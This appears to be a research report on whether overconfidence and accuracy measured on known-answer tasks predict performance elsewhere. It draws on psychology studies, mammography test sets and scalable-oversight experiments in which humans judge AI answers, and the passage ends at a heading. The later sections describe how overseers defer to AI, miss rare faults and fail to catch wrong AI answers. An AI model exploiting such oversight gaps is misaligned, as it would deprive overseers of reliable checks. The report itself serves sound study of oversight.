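- Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, like a student who believes they got five quiz answers right when they got three.
- Overplacement is an exaggerated belief that you are better than others. An overseer who ranks in the bottom tenth for catching faults, but thinks they are in the top tenth, overplaces themselves.
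- Overprecision is being too sure that you know the truth. A reviewer shows it by being certain that a program has between two and four bugs when it has nine.

One form of overconfidence can occur without the others. On a hard test, people tend to overestimate their score while believing they did worse than everyone else. Some experiments do not separate the forms. For example, someone who is 90% sure of each of ten answers but gets six right is too sure of the individual answers and has also, in effect, overestimated their score by three.

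### A quiz for eyewitnesses

Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999), in *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, asked whether performance in a known domain could be used to estimate performance in another. Jurors rely heavily on a witness's confidence, which is a weak guide to accuracy, and often nobody can establish what the witness saw. Bornstein and Zickafoose suggested giving witnesses a general-knowledge quiz, so that jurors could be more cautious about the confidence of a witness who was grossly overconfident on it.

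In the first experiment, two people spoke to a psychology class and handed out a quiz of 46 questions. Between two and seven days later, 117 of the students answered 46 questions about the two speakers, such as the colour of a shirt. Each question had four options, and students rated their confidence in each answer from 25% to 100%.

On average, students' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 16 percentage points on the quiz and 19 on the memory questions. The correlation between their overconfidence on the two tasks was 0.34. At that correlation, about 61% of people who are more overconfident than the median on one task will also be above the median on the other, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

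A second experiment, with 96 students and a film clip, gave a correlation of just 0.17, which was statistically significant only on a one-sided test. This figure may be too low because Bornstein and Zickafoose calculated it for all the students together, including the two-thirds who received feedback about overconfidence between the two tests. That feedback made them less overconfident on the second test.

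The students mainly carried over their level of confidence from one test to the other. Their average confidence on the two tests correlated at 0.33 in the first experiment and 0.49 in the second, but their accuracy correlated at only 0.09 and 0.16. Even if a person's confidence stays the same across tasks, their overconfidence changes with their accuracy. An overseer who is always 80% sure is slightly underconfident on a task where they are right 85% of the time, and badly overconfident on one where they are right 55% of the time.

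### Baseball, puzzles and body weights

Li, Hale and Moore (2025) tested 381 baseball fans for all three forms of overconfidence on three tasks. The fans predicted the winners of ten games, solved ten visual puzzles and guessed the weights of ten people from photographs. A guess within ten pounds counted as correct.

After each task, participants estimated their own score and the average score of everyone in the study. They also described how they thought everyone's scores were spread, by setting a slider for each possible score from 0 to 10. Li, Hale and Moore calculated the three forms as follows:

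- overestimation = estimated score − actual score
- overplacement = how far participants thought they had beaten the average − how far they really had
- overprecision = actual variance of everyone's scores − variance of the spread the participant described

Ten months later, 138 of the same people did the tasks again, along with a fourth. In a separate study, 135 football fans predicted ten games in each of two surveys a week apart.

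| Form | Different tasks, same session | Different tasks, same session, ten months later | Same task, one week apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Overplacement | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overprecision | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The figures for different tasks are averages. In the first session, overestimation on baseball correlated at 0.22 with overestimation on the puzzles and at 0.15 with that on weights, but the correlation between puzzles and weights was −0.01. At the average of these correlations, 0.12, about 54% of people above the median on one task will be above it on another, so an organisation that used one task to screen people for another would do little better than chance.

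People's overestimation and overplacement also changed over time. Li, Hale and Moore point out that standard personality scores correlate at about 0.92 over a week, and conclude that these two forms of overconfidence are too unstable to count as traits.

The average bias also differed greatly between tasks. Participants overestimated their scores by 3.6 points out of ten on weights and 0.5 on baseball, but underestimated them by 0.2 on the puzzles. Correlations don't show such differences because they only compare people with one another. Even if the correlation had been perfect, an organisation that tested people on the puzzles would have found no overconfidence to correct and missed a large bias on the weights.

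### A trait or a way of filling in sliders

The correlation of 0.68 for overprecision stands out because it is high for psychology, but it shows only that people who described a wide spread of scores on one task also described a wide spread on the others. The measure doesn't account for how accurate each participant was. It subtracts the actual variance of everyone's scores from each participant's figure, and because that variance is the same for every participant on a given task, subtracting it doesn't change the correlation. Participants were also describing other people's scores, and on average the spreads they described were too wide, which is the opposite of overprecision.

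Overprecision correlated more strongly between different tasks in one session (0.68) than on the same task a week or ten months apart (0.4 to 0.5). If the measure captured only a lasting trait, repeating the same task should have given at least as high a correlation as switching tasks. Part of the same-session correlation therefore probably reflects how a person happened to use the sliders that day.

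Li, Hale and Moore also tested whether different ways of measuring certainty agree. In Study 3a, 242 people identified objects in ten scrambled images and estimated their score. They then expressed their certainty about that estimate on a seven-point scale, by betting up to a dollar, by giving a 90% interval and by setting sliders. The four measures should identify the same people as most certain, but the average correlation between them was 0.11.

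Noise alone would lower these correlations, so Li, Hale and Moore simulated people who had consistent beliefs but reported them with errors. The simulated correlations averaged 0.46. This benchmark depends on how much certainty varies among the simulated people, who ranged from almost certain to almost clueless. But 27 researchers at a conference, most of them academics, had also predicted higher correlations than the study found.

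In Study 3b, 163 basketball fans predicted the result of an NBA Finals game, a task chosen in case the images had been too trivial for people to care about. The average correlation between the same four measures rose to 0.20. The rating scale, the bet and a percentage correlated fairly consistently with one another, but the width of people's intervals was almost unrelated to their bets (−0.03) or to the variance of their slider distributions (−0.06).

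The relationship between certainty and personality also depended on the format. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking used the sliders to give narrower spreads in the first study, but gave wider intervals in Studies 3a and 3b.

So the 0.68 seems to reflect mostly a habit of answering in one format. Some of that habit lasted ten months, so it may still be useful to an organisation whose known-answer tasks and target task use the same format. It would also fit Hemming, Hanea and Burgman's finding that irrelevant seed questions worked about as well as relevant ones. But an organisation that tests overseers with intervals and then asks them for percentages has little reason to expect the result to carry over.

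### How measurement error hides transfer

The low correlations for overestimation may partly reflect poor measurement. On the baseball task, participants got an average of 5.02 games right out of ten, no better than guessing, and their scores varied about as much as the number of heads in ten coin tosses. Each person's overestimation was their estimate minus a score that was largely luck, and that luck accounted for about half the variation in overestimation between people. Luck on baseball games is unrelated to performance on puzzles, so it lowers the correlation between the two tasks.

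The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between people, not from noise. If the errors on two measures are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Dividing the observed correlation between two tests by the square root of the product of their reliabilities estimates the true correlation. Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, gave 302 people a numeracy test and a reasoning test full of tempting wrong answers. Overestimation on the two tests correlated at 0.32, and the reliabilities were 0.52 and 0.70, so the corrected correlation was 0.32 / √(0.52 × 0.70) = 0.53. In a later study, the correction raised a correlation of 0.36 to 0.71.

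The corrected correlation depends on how researchers measure reliability. Binnendyk and Pennycook used the agreement between questions within one test. When they tested another group twice, 15 days apart, overestimation in the first sitting correlated with overestimation in the second at only 0.37 for numeracy and 0.42 for reasoning. Using those figures as the reliabilities would raise the 0.32 correlation between the two tests to 0.81. That is probably too high, because people took both tests in the same session and a passing mood could have raised the 0.32.

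The correction can even give an impossible correlation. For overestimation and overplacement on the reasoning test, it gives about 1.3, which Binnendyk and Pennycook reported as 1. Both measures subtract the same test score, so an unluckily low score raises both, and their errors are not independent.

In Li, Hale and Moore's overestimation result, each task could plausibly have a reliability of 0.3, since the football fans' overestimation correlated at 0.29 over a week. If so, the observed correlation of 0.12 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.40, which suggests a moderate general tendency to overestimate rather than almost none.

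But an organisation has to choose people by their measured scores, which correlate at 0.12 on these ten-question tests. The corrected figure shows what better measurement could achieve. With four times as many questions and estimates of the same quality on both tasks, reliability would rise from 0.3 to about 0.63, and the expected correlation from 0.12 to about 0.25. Correcting for noise also does not remove the difference in average bias between puzzles and weights.

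### The case for a general trait

Earlier experiments found widely varying correlations. Klayman and colleagues (1999) found that people's overestimation correlated at about 0.5 across different tests, such as estimating life expectancy in various countries. West and Stanovich (1997) compared a general-knowledge test with a game of sliding pennies into a target and found correlations of 0.07 to 0.24. These results fit the idea that overconfidence carries over better between similar tasks, but the two studies' measurements also differed.

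Binnendyk and Pennycook think that differences in performance hide a general tendency toward overconfidence, so they designed a task on which people can hardly tell how well they are doing. Participants saw ten fuzzy images for a fraction of a second each and chose which of two objects each showed. They then estimated how many they had got right beyond chance. Their estimates had almost no positive relation to their scores, so a high estimate presumably reflects a person's general belief in their own abilities.

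These estimates were fairly stable. In two studies, they correlated at 0.54 and 0.53 with the estimates the same people gave for different images 15 days later. People who gave high estimates were also worse at telling true headlines from false ones, with a correlation of −0.28. This is some evidence that the measure relates to judging other people's claims, which is closer to an overseer's work than guessing weights is. But the estimates correlated only weakly with overestimation on the numeracy test (0.25) and the reasoning test (0.18).

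The average bias on the image task may also depend on the wording of the question. Binnendyk and Pennycook asked participants how many answers they had got right beyond chance, and participants overestimated by 0.9 images out of ten. Li, Hale and Moore used the same task in Study 3a but asked for the total number right, and people underestimated by 2.1. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but an organisation could hardly use either number as a measure of a person's general overconfidence.

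Researchers on both sides of the dispute then worked together on *Is Overconfidence a Trait?* They agreed on the tests and recorded their predictions before collecting data, then gave 942 US adults several new tasks on which performance was meant to be random. People's confidence on one task was robustly related to their confidence on the others, and the two teams concluded that overconfidence "might be a trait". Li, Hale and Moore, who all took part, later noted that the study measured confidence in the same way on each task, which may have inflated the correlations.

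The two sides also disagree about whether to subtract accuracy from confidence. Binnendyk and Pennycook argue that on a task like theirs, subtracting a random score only adds noise. Li, Hale and Moore reply that overconfidence is by definition a comparison between confidence and the truth. Their reply seems right for overseers, because an organisation wants to know how often an overseer's confident verdicts are wrong. It can't learn that from a stable level of confidence without some evidence about accuracy on the target task.

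Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, make the most recent case that overconfidence is a trait. They accept that individual measures tend to correlate modestly, but analyse many of them together to find what they share. They report a "core overconfidence" that is common to all three forms and stable over short and long periods. This core remained when they minimised the correlations in accuracy between tasks, so it doesn't seem to reflect ability in one narrow field.

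People could have a general tendency toward overconfidence even if overconfidence on one task only weakly predicts overconfidence on another. Suppose ten measures of overconfidence all correlate with one another at 0.15 because of a single shared tendency. Their average would correlate with that tendency at about 0.80, making it a good measure of the trait. But it would correlate with another such measure at only about 0.31, because most of the variation in that measure would come from noise and task-specific factors. Testing overseers on many tasks is therefore much better than testing them on one, but it may still predict their overconfidence on a particular target task poorly.

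### Confidence calibration and resolution

An organisation may care more about resolution than about overall overconfidence, because an overseer with good resolution is less confident in the verdicts that need a second reader. In *Does domain matter?*, Dentakos, Saoud and colleagues (2019) tested calibration and resolution on general knowledge, financial calculations, probability calculations and recognising emotions. People who were well calibrated on one task tended to be well calibrated on others, but resolution did not carry over.

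*Do You Know What You Don't Know?* (Dentakos, 2019), a dissertation apparently based on the same participants, gives figures for 136 people on three of the tasks. It measures calibration as the gap between a person's average confidence and the share of their answers that were right.

| Pair of tasks | Correlation in calibration | Correlation in resolution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and financial calculation | 0.34 | −0.17 |
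| General knowledge and probability calculation | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Financial and probability calculation | 0.49 | 0.08 |

Calibration carried over best between the two calculation tasks. Ability may explain part of this, because people who got more answers right were also better calibrated on every task. Someone good at arithmetic would then look well calibrated on both calculation tasks without having any general insight into their own errors.

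None of the correlations in resolution was statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that resolution doesn't transfer. Resolution compares a person's confidence in right answers with their confidence in wrong ones, and a short test provides few answers to compare. Bornstein and Zickafoose cite earlier research that failed to find stable resolution even between questions on the same subject, and a score that noisy can't reliably predict resolution on a different task. Their own experiments found small positive correlations, 0.16 and 0.24, between general knowledge and eyewitness memory.

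Newer studies have used better measures, including metacognitive efficiency, which is resolution relative to the person's performance on the task. *Metacognition in Decision-Making Across Domains and Modalities* (2026) analysed ten tasks from three studies in Denmark and Poland, with between 253 and 547 adults. It found weak generality across tasks, with perceptual tasks forming one group and cognitive tasks another. Efficiency correlated more strongly across tasks when the researchers used a statistical method that estimates everybody's scores together and allows for the noise in each, as one would expect if noise had been hiding some of the transfer.

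This suggests choosing known-answer tasks that require the same kind of thinking as the target task, but tasks that seem similar can still differ in how well people judge their own performance. *Domain generality in metacognitive ability* (2025) tested visual perception, memory for events, and trivia about nutrition and the global economy. Metacognition on different tasks shared up to 15–20% of its variance, a correlation of about 0.4. The two kinds of trivia had the lowest correlation, even though the researchers had matched them for difficulty and format.

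Something like resolution may carry over even between tasks with no right answers. In *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making*, people chose between gambles in one task and between money now or later in another. The researchers inferred each person's preferences from their choices, then estimated how unreliably the person judged their own certainty. These estimates correlated at 0.58 between the two tasks (95% interval 0.29 to 0.80). An organisation might similarly be able to measure, without an answer key, whether an overseer's confidence follows their own preferences. But an overseer who consistently prefers persuasive wrong answers would do well on this measure.

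### Training on trivia

If training eliminated overconfidence across tasks, an organisation would have less need to measure how each person's bias carries over. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people repeated feedback on the probabilities they assigned to answers. Their calibration improved, but their resolution did not, and almost all of the improvement came after the first feedback session. The benefit carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

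In their second experiment, Bornstein and Zickafoose tested whether feedback on a general knowledge quiz would help with eyewitness memory. Before asking about the film clip, they told some students that they had been overconfident on the quiz, told others that most people are overconfident, and told the rest nothing.

| Feedback | Average confidence on film questions | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
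| None | 69% | 17 points |
| "Most people are overconfident" | 58% | 10 points |
| "You were overconfident" | 54% | 2 points |

Feedback about one subject clearly reduced students' overconfidence on another. But it didn't improve their resolution or their calibration score, which is based on the squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level.

The result for calibration is less discouraging than it looks, because an experiment with 32 people in each group could easily miss the expected improvement. If feedback lowers average overconfidence from 17 points to 6 (the average of the two feedback groups) and changes nothing else, the calibration score should improve by only about 0.025. Students' scores averaged 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The result for resolution is easier to explain, because lowering every confidence rating by the same amount leaves their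 order unchanged and so can't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

Other studies of feedback found different effects. Bornstein and Zickafoose cite two in which feedback improved resolution but not calibration, and one in which it improved calibration only on easy questions. Binnendyk and Pennycook cite a forecasting experiment by Niu and Harvey (2022) in which overconfidence stayed lower after the feedback stopped, but the task was the same. The short course that improved tournament forecasters' scores also taught them how to make better estimates, so the improvement may not have come from calibration training.

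Training that mainly teaches people to lower their confidence can also do harm. Li, Hale and Moore's participants greatly overestimated their scores on the weights but slightly underestimated them on the puzzles. Someone who learned from the weights to lower every estimate would have estimated their puzzle score less accurately. Similarly, an overseer trained on difficult trivia might doubt themselves too much on a target task they can judge well.

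## Radiologists on test sets and in the clinic

The overconfidence experiments changed the task but kept the setting much the same. Breast screening lets researchers do the reverse, because radiologists look for the same disease on test sets and in the clinic. Researchers can also learn, often years later, which clinical verdicts were right, so they can compare a radiologist's errors in the two settings directly. An organisation can't do this for an overseer on a target task.

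### How a screening test works

The reader of a mammogram (a breast X-ray) either clears the woman until her next screening or recalls her for further tests. All UK readers must take part in a scheme called PERFORMS, which releases a set of 60 cases twice a year (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023, conference abstract).

*The relationship between mammography readers real-life performance and performance in a test-set*, a study of the scheme in England, explains that the organisers build each set from challenging cases whose outcomes they know. Biopsies confirm the cancers, and a normal case qualifies only if the woman's next mammogram, three years later, is also normal. Typically about 35% of the cases are cancers. In ordinary screening, English readers find about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, so most sets of 60 ordinary cases would contain none. Readers know that their answers won't affect any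 patient.

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader recalls, and specificity is the share of healthy women that the reader clears. If a test set has 20 cancers and 40 healthy women, a reader who recalls 16 of the cancers and clears 30 of the healthy women has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 75%. If clearing a mammogram corresponds to approving an output, specificity is s in the correction formula, and the false-approval rate f is 100% minus sensitivity, or 20% in this example.

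### Six comparisons of the same people

Rutter and Taplin (2000) tested 27 US mammographers on 113 cases, 30 of them cancers, and compared the results with several years of their clinical work. *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set and Performance* (Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2017) made the same comparison with 83 US radiologists and five test sets. It also describes a 2009 study of 39 PERFORMS readers by Scott and colleagues.

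Two studies come from Australia. *Does sensitivity measured from screening test-sets predict clinical performance?* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2014) compared 41 radiologists' test sensitivity with their cancer detection rates at work. *Certain performance values arising from mammographic test set readings correlate well with clinical audit* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2015) compared 20 radiologists' results on a 60-case test with two years of clinical records. The English PERFORMS study is the largest, with 452 readers who each completed at least five test sets and read at least 4,500 real cases over three years.

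| Study | Readers | Correlation between test and clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Rutter and Taplin | 27 | Sensitivity 0.18, specificity 0.41 |
| Scott and colleagues | 39 | 0.29 to 0.41 on several measures |
| Soh and colleagues (2014) | 41 | Test sensitivity and cancers found, 0.44 to 0.55 |
| Soh and colleagues (2015) | 20 | Sensitivity 0.57, nothing significant for test specificity |
| Miglioretti and colleagues | 83 | Sensitivity 0.15, specificity 0.14 |
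| English PERFORMS study | 452 | Cancers found 0.18, recall rate 0.15, share of recalled women with cancer 0.26 |

These correlations are all positive but range from very weak to moderate. At a correlation of 0.18, about 56% of readers who score above the median on the test are also above the median in the clinic. At 0.57, about 69% are.

### Why the correlations differ

Chance explains part of the disagreement. With 20 readers, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so a small study that highlights its significant results tends to report large correlations. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.57 correlation runs from roughly 0.17 to 0.81. The English study, with 452 readers, is a better guide to what a test score predicts in practice.

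Chance also lowers the correlations, because even a busy reader sees few cancers. A reader in the English study with the minimum of 4,500 cases would expect to find about 35 cancers, and luck alone would typically move that number by about 6 either way. This gives a standard deviation of 1.3 cancers per 1,000 women from luck, compared with an actual standard deviation of 1.55 among all 452 readers. Readers with more cases have steadier records, but if noise caused half the variation in both the test scores and the clinical rates, the correlation of 0.18 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.36. The problem is worse in the US data, where the radiologists studied by Miglioretti and colleagues saw an average of 26 cancers in three years. With that few cancers, a radiologist who really catches 87% could easily have a recorded sensitivity anywhere from 74% to 100%.

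How well test results predict clinical performance also depends on the measure. A reader who recalls women readily will have high sensitivity and low specificity in both settings, without being any better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Rutter and Taplin separated readiness to recall from the ability to distinguish cancers from healthy tissue, and estimated correlations between test and clinic of 0.22 for the first and −0.03 for the second. Both estimates are very uncertain with 27 people, but they suggest that readiness to recall may carry over to the clinic better than skill does.

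A later Australian study, *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern. It examined how 41 readers' clinical detection rates changed after they first took a test set. The change correlated at 0.69 with test sensitivity and −0.53 with test specificity, but only 0.07 with a measure of overall accuracy that doesn't depend on how readily a reader recalls patients. The readers who improved more therefore tended to be those who had recalled more freely on the test.

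The 0.69 is probably too high. A typical reader in that study would find about 44 cancers in two years, and luck alone would often change such a reader's rate by 12 per 10,000 women from one two-year period to the next. Among the readers whose rates rose, the median rise was about 10 per 10,000. If much of the change was luck, a test score could hardly have predicted it so well.

The choice of cases may also matter. Miglioretti and colleagues varied whether their test sets had 15 or 30 cancers, and gave some sets more cancers that were hard to see. On the sets with 15 cancers and more hard-to-see ones among them, test sensitivity had a correlation of 0.37 with clinical sensitivity. The correlation rose to 0.46 when they scored the test against an expert panel's recall recommendations, which included some healthy women whose images needed a closer look. On the sets with 30 cancers, the corresponding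 correlations were −0.13 and −0.28, neither clearly different from zero.

Hard cases probably predict better for the same reason that very easy gold questions are a poor test of crowd workers. The benefit of having fewer cancers is harder to explain, because a score based on 15 cancers is noisier than one based on 30, which should lower the correlation. Miglioretti and colleagues suggest that the sets with fewer cancers are closer to clinical practice, but they say the reason is unclear. They also compared several groupings of the sets and several ways of scoring them, and the 0.46 comes from just 36 sets of readings, so it could be partly luck.

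### Finding the weakest readers

PERFORMS mainly uses its scores to flag readers who score far below everyone else, so that they can get help or further training. In the English study, 56 of the 452 readers had been flagged at least once in three years. At work, the flagged readers found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.9 for the others. Among the women they recalled, 14% had cancer, compared with 17% for the others.

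Over 5,000 mammograms a year, the difference in detection is three or four cancers that a second reader would have to catch. This difference is useful for judging a group but much less useful for judging an individual. The two groups' detection rates overlap so much that a randomly chosen flagged reader would have a lower rate than a randomly chosen unflagged one only about 63% of the time. The result may not apply to all readers, because 124 of the 706 invited declined to share their clinical data.

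The flags are still useful because, according to the English study, years of poor performance can pass before a clinical audit detects it. Even then, the audit may be incomplete, since some missed cancers take years to appear and may never enter the records.

### The laboratory effect

Correlations can't show whether everybody does better or worse on the test than in the clinic. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists re-read, in the laboratory, mammograms they had originally judged in the clinic. The radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from one another there. A test like this would make radiologists look worse and more varied than they are at work.

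Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found the opposite tendency in Australia. Ten readers each re-read 200 of their own cases under test conditions, and their sensitivity tended to be higher than in the clinic, although the difference was not significant. Soh and colleagues attribute the disagreement with Gur and colleagues' results to the information the readers had. Gur and colleagues' radiologists had computer-aided detection only in the clinic, while the Australian readers had nearly the same information in both settings.

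Soh and colleagues' choice of cases could also have produced the higher sensitivity. Each reader's set was meant to include ten cancers that the reader had caught and ten they had missed, which fixed their clinical sensitivity at 50% whatever their real ability. A reader who missed a cancer through a moment's inattention will often catch it the next time. When five other readers judged one of these sets, their median sensitivity was 70%, although the original reader had caught only half the cancers.

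Individual verdicts were fairly stable between clinic and test. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the readers' test verdicts agreed with their clinical ones at 0.72 to 0.73 when they could see the woman's earlier mammograms, and at 0.69 when they couldn't. The five other readers, who judged the same cases twice under identical test conditions, agreed with themselves at only 0.77. So most of the inconsistency between clinic and test was the ordinary variation in how people judge the same case twice.

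### Missing what is rare

Cancer is also more common in test sets than in screening, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Other researchers have replicated this low-prevalence effect many times.

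Trained readers seem to show it too. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a US hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The additions raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an added case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read all 100 cases in one laboratory session.

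| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women recalled | 20% | 27% |

Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory. Those seven were clearly visible to trained readers who expected to find cancer.

Psychologists mostly explain the effect as a change of threshold: when targets are rare, people need stronger evidence before they report one. They then miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. Miglioretti and colleagues cite an experiment with chest images in which the frequency of abnormalities didn't affect 14 radiologists' overall accuracy, but a later analysis found that it did affect their confidence.

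A change of threshold may not fully explain the hospital results. In a standard model of detection, a lower threshold that cut misses from 30% to 12% would have raised false alarms from 20% to about 42%, not the 27% observed. The radiologists may also have concentrated harder in the laboratory, or the gap may be due to chance, since the clinic figure comes from only 50 readings of cancers. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the setting changed along with the frequency of cancer. They doubt that motivation explains the result, because they would expect people to try harder for real patients.

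### From half the cases to one in a hundred

A calculation with these figures shows how a test in which half the cases are cancers can mislead. Suppose 10,000 women have mammograms and 100 of them have cancer.

| Of 10,000 women, 100 with cancer | With laboratory error rates | With clinic error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 12 | 30 |
| Healthy women cleared | 7,227 | 7,920 |
| All women cleared | 7,239 | 7,950 |
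| Share of cleared women with cancer | 0.17% | 0.38% |

If we apply the laboratory error rates to the clinic and account for cancer being much rarer there, we predict 12 missed cancers, but the radiologists would miss 30.

The correction formula would at least show that something had changed. With s = 0.73 and f = 0.12 from the laboratory and a clearance rate of 0.795 in the clinic, it gives p = 0.675 / 0.61 = 1.11, which would mean that 111% of the women were healthy. This impossible result comes almost entirely from the change in s. When 99% of women are healthy, the overall clearance rate is nearly the same as s, and 18 extra missed cancers raise it by less than 0.2 percentage points. The clearance rate can therefore show a clinic that its readers are recalling fewer healthy women, but not how many more cancers they are missing. An overseer who sees mostly acceptable AI outputs may likewise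 miss more of the faulty ones than a test full of faults would suggest.

Evans and colleagues think hospitals could routinely add known cases to normal work to check readers under real conditions. Crowd-work organisers do this with gold questions, but it is very slow when the added cases must stay rare. The 50 cancers in the experiment came to fewer than four per radiologist. At that pace, each radiologist would need more than ten years to see 50.

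Adding known-answer cases more often changes the behaviour that the hospital wants to measure. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, researchers added fake targets to a simulated screening task. Participants found more of the targets, but in one experiment their false alarms almost tripled, and the participants became no better at telling targets from everything else.

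## Human judges of AI answers in scalable oversight experiments

People who judge AI answers, unlike radiologists reading a mammogram, are checking a system that may outperform them in the subject. Researchers mostly study this by giving judges known-answer tasks and having a stronger AI system supply an answer, an argument or some other help.

The two most discussed biases are automation bias, the tendency to assume a machine's answer is right and overlook evidence against it, and confirmation bias, the more general tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A judge who reads the AI's answer before checking it is exposed to both.

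### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a version of this design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which an AI system is better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers out of the AI without the specialists' help, and the specialists then check the results. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a chatbot, and doctors would mark it. The specialists provide an answer key that would be missing if the AI were better than everyone.

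Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) first tried the idea in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using existing answer keys in place of live specialists. Five people answered specialised exam questions. Five others answered questions about a 5,000-word story in five minutes, too little time to read it. Everyone answered 100 questions while chatting with a language model and then 100 different ones without it.

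| Average accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the AI clearly did better than either people or the AI alone. However, each figure for people comes from only four participants, because the researchers dropped one person from each group who had done better unaided than the AI. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which overseers can't do on a target task. This probably made little difference, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

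The AI changed people's confidence as well as their accuracy. On the exam questions, people were about 3 percentage points underconfident alone and about 5 points overconfident with the AI. On the stories, the AI reduced their underconfidence from 11 points to 2. An organisation that measured confidence on unaided exam questions would therefore have adjusted these people's assisted verdicts in the wrong direction. Combining people's judgments also produced overconfident answers. When the group's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories.

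### Knowledge that the AI lacked

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the transcripts from Bowman and colleagues' experiment and found that, on exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. This is the opposite of what might be expected if cross-examining the AI had helped participants, as Bowman and colleagues thought. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger AI, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In the conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues add that accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages.

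Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the gain came from people answering the question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the AI said. A person who does this can beat the AI without judging any of its arguments. The evidence is only suggestive, because harder questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes whatever strategy people used. The stories showed no such pattern in either data set. Nobody could have known the answers to questions about the stories beforehand, so something else must explain the gain there.

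An overseer who answers the questions they think they know and accepts the AI's answer to the rest adds less as the AI improves. Suppose a person thinks they know the answer to 40% of questions and is right about 95% of those. If the AI is right 60% of the time on every kind of question, the pair will get 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 74% right, 14 points more than the AI alone. If the AI is right 97% of the time, the same person and the AI will get 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.97 = 96.2% right, slightly less than the AI alone. A high score on known-answer tasks may therefore show only that an overseer knew things the AI did not, which is weak evidence of how they will do with a better AI or in a less familiar subject.

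### Judges compared with simple deference

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects that few participants knew: contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on exactly three in four, and told participants that it was usually but not always right. Anyone who accepted every AI answer would have scored 75%.

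In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, one per subject. They made a first guess, chatted freely with GPT-3.5 and answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have got by deferring to the model.

| | AI's answer right | AI's answer wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges after talking to the AI | about 82% | 38% | 71% |
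| Always accepting the AI's answer | 100% | 0% | 75% |

The judges reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the AI had got wrong when the researchers asked it directly beforehand, but failed to do so on about 100 that it had got right. The figure of 72 overstates their ability to find faults, because the AI supported the correct answer in 20 of those conversations. In 40 of the 72, about a fifth of all the questions the AI had got wrong, the judges caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by probing it.

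In the correction formula, s was about 0.82 and the false-approval rate f was about 0.62, counting judges who stayed at 50–50 as approving. The formula is least reliable when judges can hardly tell good answers from faulty ones, as was the case here.

Half the participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, and the gain from talking to the AI did not differ significantly between the groups. The arguments also made people less willing to move towards the AI's answer, which worsened their probability scores because the AI was usually right. Whether the extra caution helps depends on how often the AI errs on the target task.

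The second experiment gave judges much better conditions. The researchers paid 106 freelancers at least $17.50 a question to answer 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read an answer from GPT-4, revised their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Half the participants also received six AI-written questions to guide their research.

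Participants with the guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so 20 minutes of research per question didn't beat simply deferring to GPT-4. The guidance was partly to blame, since specialists who reviewed it for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-specialist towards the right answer.

Participants could average close to 75% without simply deferring to the AI. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would score exactly 75%, but so would someone who caught four of the 12 wrong answers and rejected four of the 36 right ones. Overall accuracy hides the difference between their false-approval rates, which would be 100% and 67%.

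### Confidence that rose with research

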